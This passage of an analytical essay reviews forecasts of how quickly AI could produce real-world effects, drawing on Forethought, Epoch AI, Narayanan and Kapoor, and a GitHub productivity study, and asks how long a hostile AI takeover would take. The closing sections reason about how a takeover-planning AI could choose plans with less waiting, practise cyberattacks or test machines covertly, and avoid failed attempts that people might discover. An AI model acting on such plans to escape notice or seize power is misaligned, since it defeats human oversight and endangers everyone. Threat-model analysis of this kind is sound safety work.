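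His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, is about slow institutions, which it compares to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. In a takeover, slow institutions would delay an AI that needed official permission but help one that officials were trying to stop.

A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion, objects that Amodei imagines AIs that are mainly faster than people, when they could also be radically smarter. The commenter sees no reason why progress should stop at the level of the best humans. Amodei partly answers this in a footnote, where he expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly but thinks other factors will eventually limit what the extra intelligence achieves. This is true if every mind needs about the same number of experiments. If a much smarter AI needs far fewer, the delay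 he treats as constant would be shorter for that AI. Neither he nor the commenter offers a way to find out how many it would need.

### Fast invention and slow adoption

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar figure by a different method. It measures research effort by the number of human researchers who would be needed to do the same work. It estimates that the effort AI systems can supply grows at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work, it calculates that effort must grow at least 600-fold over a decade to fit a century of technological progress into that decade. In its conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year once AIs match human researchers, or about ten millionfold in ten years,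 which would be enough for more than 300 years of progress.

The paper concedes that this simple model leaves out physical experiments, equipment and tests that have to follow one another. It gives three reasons why they wouldn't prevent a century of progress in a decade:

- Average progress doesn't depend on the slowest field. Medicine could stand still while mathematics, computer science and computational biology raced ahead.
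- AIs could put the equivalent of millions of years of thought into designing the best experiments and analysing the results.
- Developers could train AIs specifically for research, whereas human brains evolved for other purposes.

To be cautious, the paper assumes that these obstacles raise the required increase in effort from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Even the conservative scenario exceeds this by a factor of 1,000.

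This allowance assumes that more thought can always make up for waiting, which isn't true of construction. This may not matter much for the paper's own conclusion, because a decade has room for several two-year waits, and fast progress in some fields can compensate for slow progress in others. But a takeover plan depends on particular technologies, so the average rate of progress across fields is a poor guide to how long it would take. Rapid progress in mathematics can't replace a new kind of factory if the plan needs one, while a plan that needs only software could go much faster than the average.

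The paper describes what fast progress would be like for the people who have to respond, though it doesn't discuss takeover in depth. If the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. The effect would be similar if technology had advanced at its usual pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. With progress ten times as fast, a takeover plan that took two years would coincide with 20 years' worth of other new technology, so people would have two years to notice the plan but far more to distract them.

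The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. Their paper "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide this process into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as a large language model; companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor; some people start using the product; and finally people and organisations adapt to what it can do. Each stage takes time, and Narayanan sees a big gap between models and useful products.

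Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, and that this would hold even if AI improved itself. Many limits on AI's power therefore lie outside the AI, and they think that is where those limits should be. This view is partly a forecast and partly advice, because people can decide how much control to give AI.

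According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AlphaZero taught itself chess in four hours, while self-driving cars have taken decades with a similar approach. Developers have to keep each round of practice safe, which limits how fast the cars can learn. A hostile AI might not mind hurting people while it practised, but crashes would still destroy its equipment and attract attention.

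Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Forethought less than it seems, because they mostly discuss adoption and Forethought mostly discusses invention. Laboratories could invent a century's worth of medicine in ten years, and hospitals could still need decades to start using it. Slow adoption would delay takeover most in scenarios where people give AIs robots, weapons and authority, such as Karnofsky's and *AI 2027*. It would hardly delay an AI that invented a weapon in secret, since the AI would be the weapon's only user.

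*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies. The objection is reasonable, because effects that start slowly could speed up later. A slow start would still give people time to decide where the limits should be.

### One technology at a time

Epoch AI argues that hardly anyone has tried to estimate how long specific technologies would take to develop. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) discusses the claim that the world will have molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft a few years after AI automates AI research. The claim assumes that AIs will quickly become far better than human experts, which Epoch AI has studied and finds plausible. It also assumes that enough such AIs could build these things within a couple of years,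 and Epoch AI considers this the missing half of the debate. A nuclear weapon is much harder to develop than an axe, whoever does the work, so the time needed must depend on the technology as well as on the AI.

Epoch AI proposes a method with three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it precisely. An example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onwards.
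2. State what the AIs can do, how many there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control.
3. Estimate how long these AIs would need, or what resources.

Epoch AI argues that most earlier work on this subject addressed a different question. Economists have estimated how AI would affect total output, but those estimates are little help in predicting when any one invention would arrive. Other writers point to fruit flies, whose population can double in days, but this shows only that some physical things can multiply quickly. Engineers have worked out detailed designs for future machines without estimating how much sooner large numbers of AIs would build them. Epoch AI knows of only one public example of the kind of work it has in mind, by Damon Binder. He designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double within weeks. His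 result doesn't include the time needed to get the robots.

Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for such estimates. Epoch AI replies with two examples of successful foresight. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described worldwide communication by satellite about 19 years in advance. Epoch AI acknowledges that it selected successful cases. These cases also support only part of the proposal, because both men showed that something could work, not how long it would take to build. Takeover arguments depend on that length of time, which is harder to calculate.

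Epoch AI suggests a reply to critics who might also say that nobody can model a superintelligence, which is to model something weaker, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If they could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter AIs could too. This sets only an upper limit on the time needed. If the expert-level AIs would need 30 years, a superintelligence might still find a quicker way, but people who disagreed about this would at least know which ability they were disagreeing about.

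Some of this work has been done, but titotal and the commenter on the diamondoid essay were only guessing, and Denain and Rivière's robot estimates leave out superintelligent managers. Epoch AI's complaint seems justified for the technologies that matter most to the fastest takeover scenarios.

### More code, slightly more software

Software is one of the few fields where researchers can already measure how a gain at one stage affects the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect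 of adopting all three.

| What the researchers counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The researchers attribute the gap to the fact that people still review the code and decide when to publish it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that each stage needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, so more code is of little use without people to check it. They also found that the number of new apps across four large marketplaces had risen overall since mid-2025, but people didn't use new apps any more than before in the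 first three months after launch.

Amdahl's law can convert these figures into a share, *a*, although the result is not very meaningful. If writing code became 17.3 times as fast, measured in lines, and releases came 1.3 times as fast, *a* would be 0.24. It would be 0.36 if coding speed were measured in commits.

Neither number measures how much of a takeover plan faster thinking could speed up. The study measures how much developers produce in a week, not how long a project takes. A team might publish as often as before but put much more into each release. The 30% also leaves out any contribution from agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases themselves. A takeover plan depends on a few steps succeeding, not on producing thousands of popular apps, and an AI working for itself wouldn't have to wait for a person to approve its code. Demirer and colleagues warn that their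 estimates may not apply even to other ordinary uses of AI.

In other settings too, a large gain at one stage can probably shrink to a small one if later stages don't speed up. But the later stages can change. Autocomplete raised releases by about 10%, and the agents that work alongside developers added another 20%. These agents help with more than typing, and their effect on pull requests was larger than the researchers' model predicted from autocomplete alone. As AI takes over more of the reviewing, more of the process may speed up.

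### Choosing a plan with less waiting

All these estimates start from work that people have organised around the speed of human thought. People will run a week-long experiment if it saves them a year of thinking. A mind that could do a year of thinking in a few hours would often do better to skip the experiment and do the thinking.

This is the main reply to anyone who derives a speed limit from human projects, from Kelly's "thinkism" onwards. The accelerable fraction belongs to a plan, not to a goal, and a better planner may choose a different plan. The online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which concedes that experiments would slow a fast mind, relies on a version of this reply. Suppose there are two ways to reach the same goal:

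| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, at human speed | 2 years | 40 years |
| Waiting | 3 years | 3 months |
| Total for people | 5 years | 40 years and 3 months |
| *a* | 0.4 | 0.994 |
| Total at *s* = 1,000 | 3 years | 3 and a half months |

People would choose Plan A, but an AI that thinks a thousand times faster would choose Plan B and finish in three and a half months. Plan B becomes quicker at about 14 times human speed, which is well within Amodei's range. People might never work out Plan B in any detail. Somebody who studied their project would correctly find that faster thinking can shorten only 40% of it, but might wrongly conclude that an AI would need three years.

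The reply correctly shows that estimates based on human projects can be much too long, and that *a* may rise as the planner gets faster, but it doesn't show that Plan B exists. For some goals, every route may include a slow step, such as growing an organism or building a power station. CRISPR is a shortcut that people overlooked for decades, but nobody knows how many goals have such a shortcut.

Plan B saves time mainly by replacing tests with thought, so its success depends more heavily on predictions that nobody has checked. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success and a failure means starting again, the AI would need five attempts on average, which would take about 17 months. Assuming Plan A is certain to work, Plan B is faster on average as long as each attempt has more than about a 10% chance of success. But the first attempt must succeed for Plan B to take only three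 and a half months and leave no failed attempts for people to discover.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, doubts that plans made in isolation would work. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he discusses whether AIs could become superintelligent inside a data centre, not whether they could take over, but the reasoning applies to both. He argues that getting good at most things takes practice, which means making one attempt after another in the real world. For many tasks, the data an AI would need don't exist yet, so learning more efficiently wouldn't help. The AI couldn't simulate the data either, because they depend on what millions of people will turn out to want.

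An isolated AI would also struggle to know whether it was improving. Reed mentions a coding test on which the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. He also gives the example of a complicated board game that lasts about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning for it, and his plan is usually useless within five minutes.

Transformer contrasts Reed's view with that of Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought. Davidson argues that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than Waymo needed for its self-driving cars. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person might therefore need very little practice in the real world. The comparison understates the practice needed a little, since the teenager has already spent about 16 years learning how the physical world behaves. But if an AI could get that general knowledge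 from simulations and existing data, the last 20 hours wouldn't delay it much.

The two views are easier to reconcile for some skills than for others. How quickly practice goes depends on how long each attempt takes, which is seconds in driving and months in running a chip factory. Reed imagines every employee of the chip maker TSMC wearing a camera to record how the work is done. He expects the recording to take months and the first attempt to learn from it to fail, and he thinks such delays could add several years. Transformer reports that even people who expect AI to become superintelligent quickly mostly agree that the need to run experiments one after another would then delay its effects on the world.

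An AI planning a takeover could practise only some of the steps. It could try a cyberattack thousands of times on its own copy of the target software. It could also test a machine in a hidden workshop, though only as fast as the machine runs. But it couldn't practise overthrowing a government without risking detection, so it would have to rely on simulations and history, and get that step right the first time.
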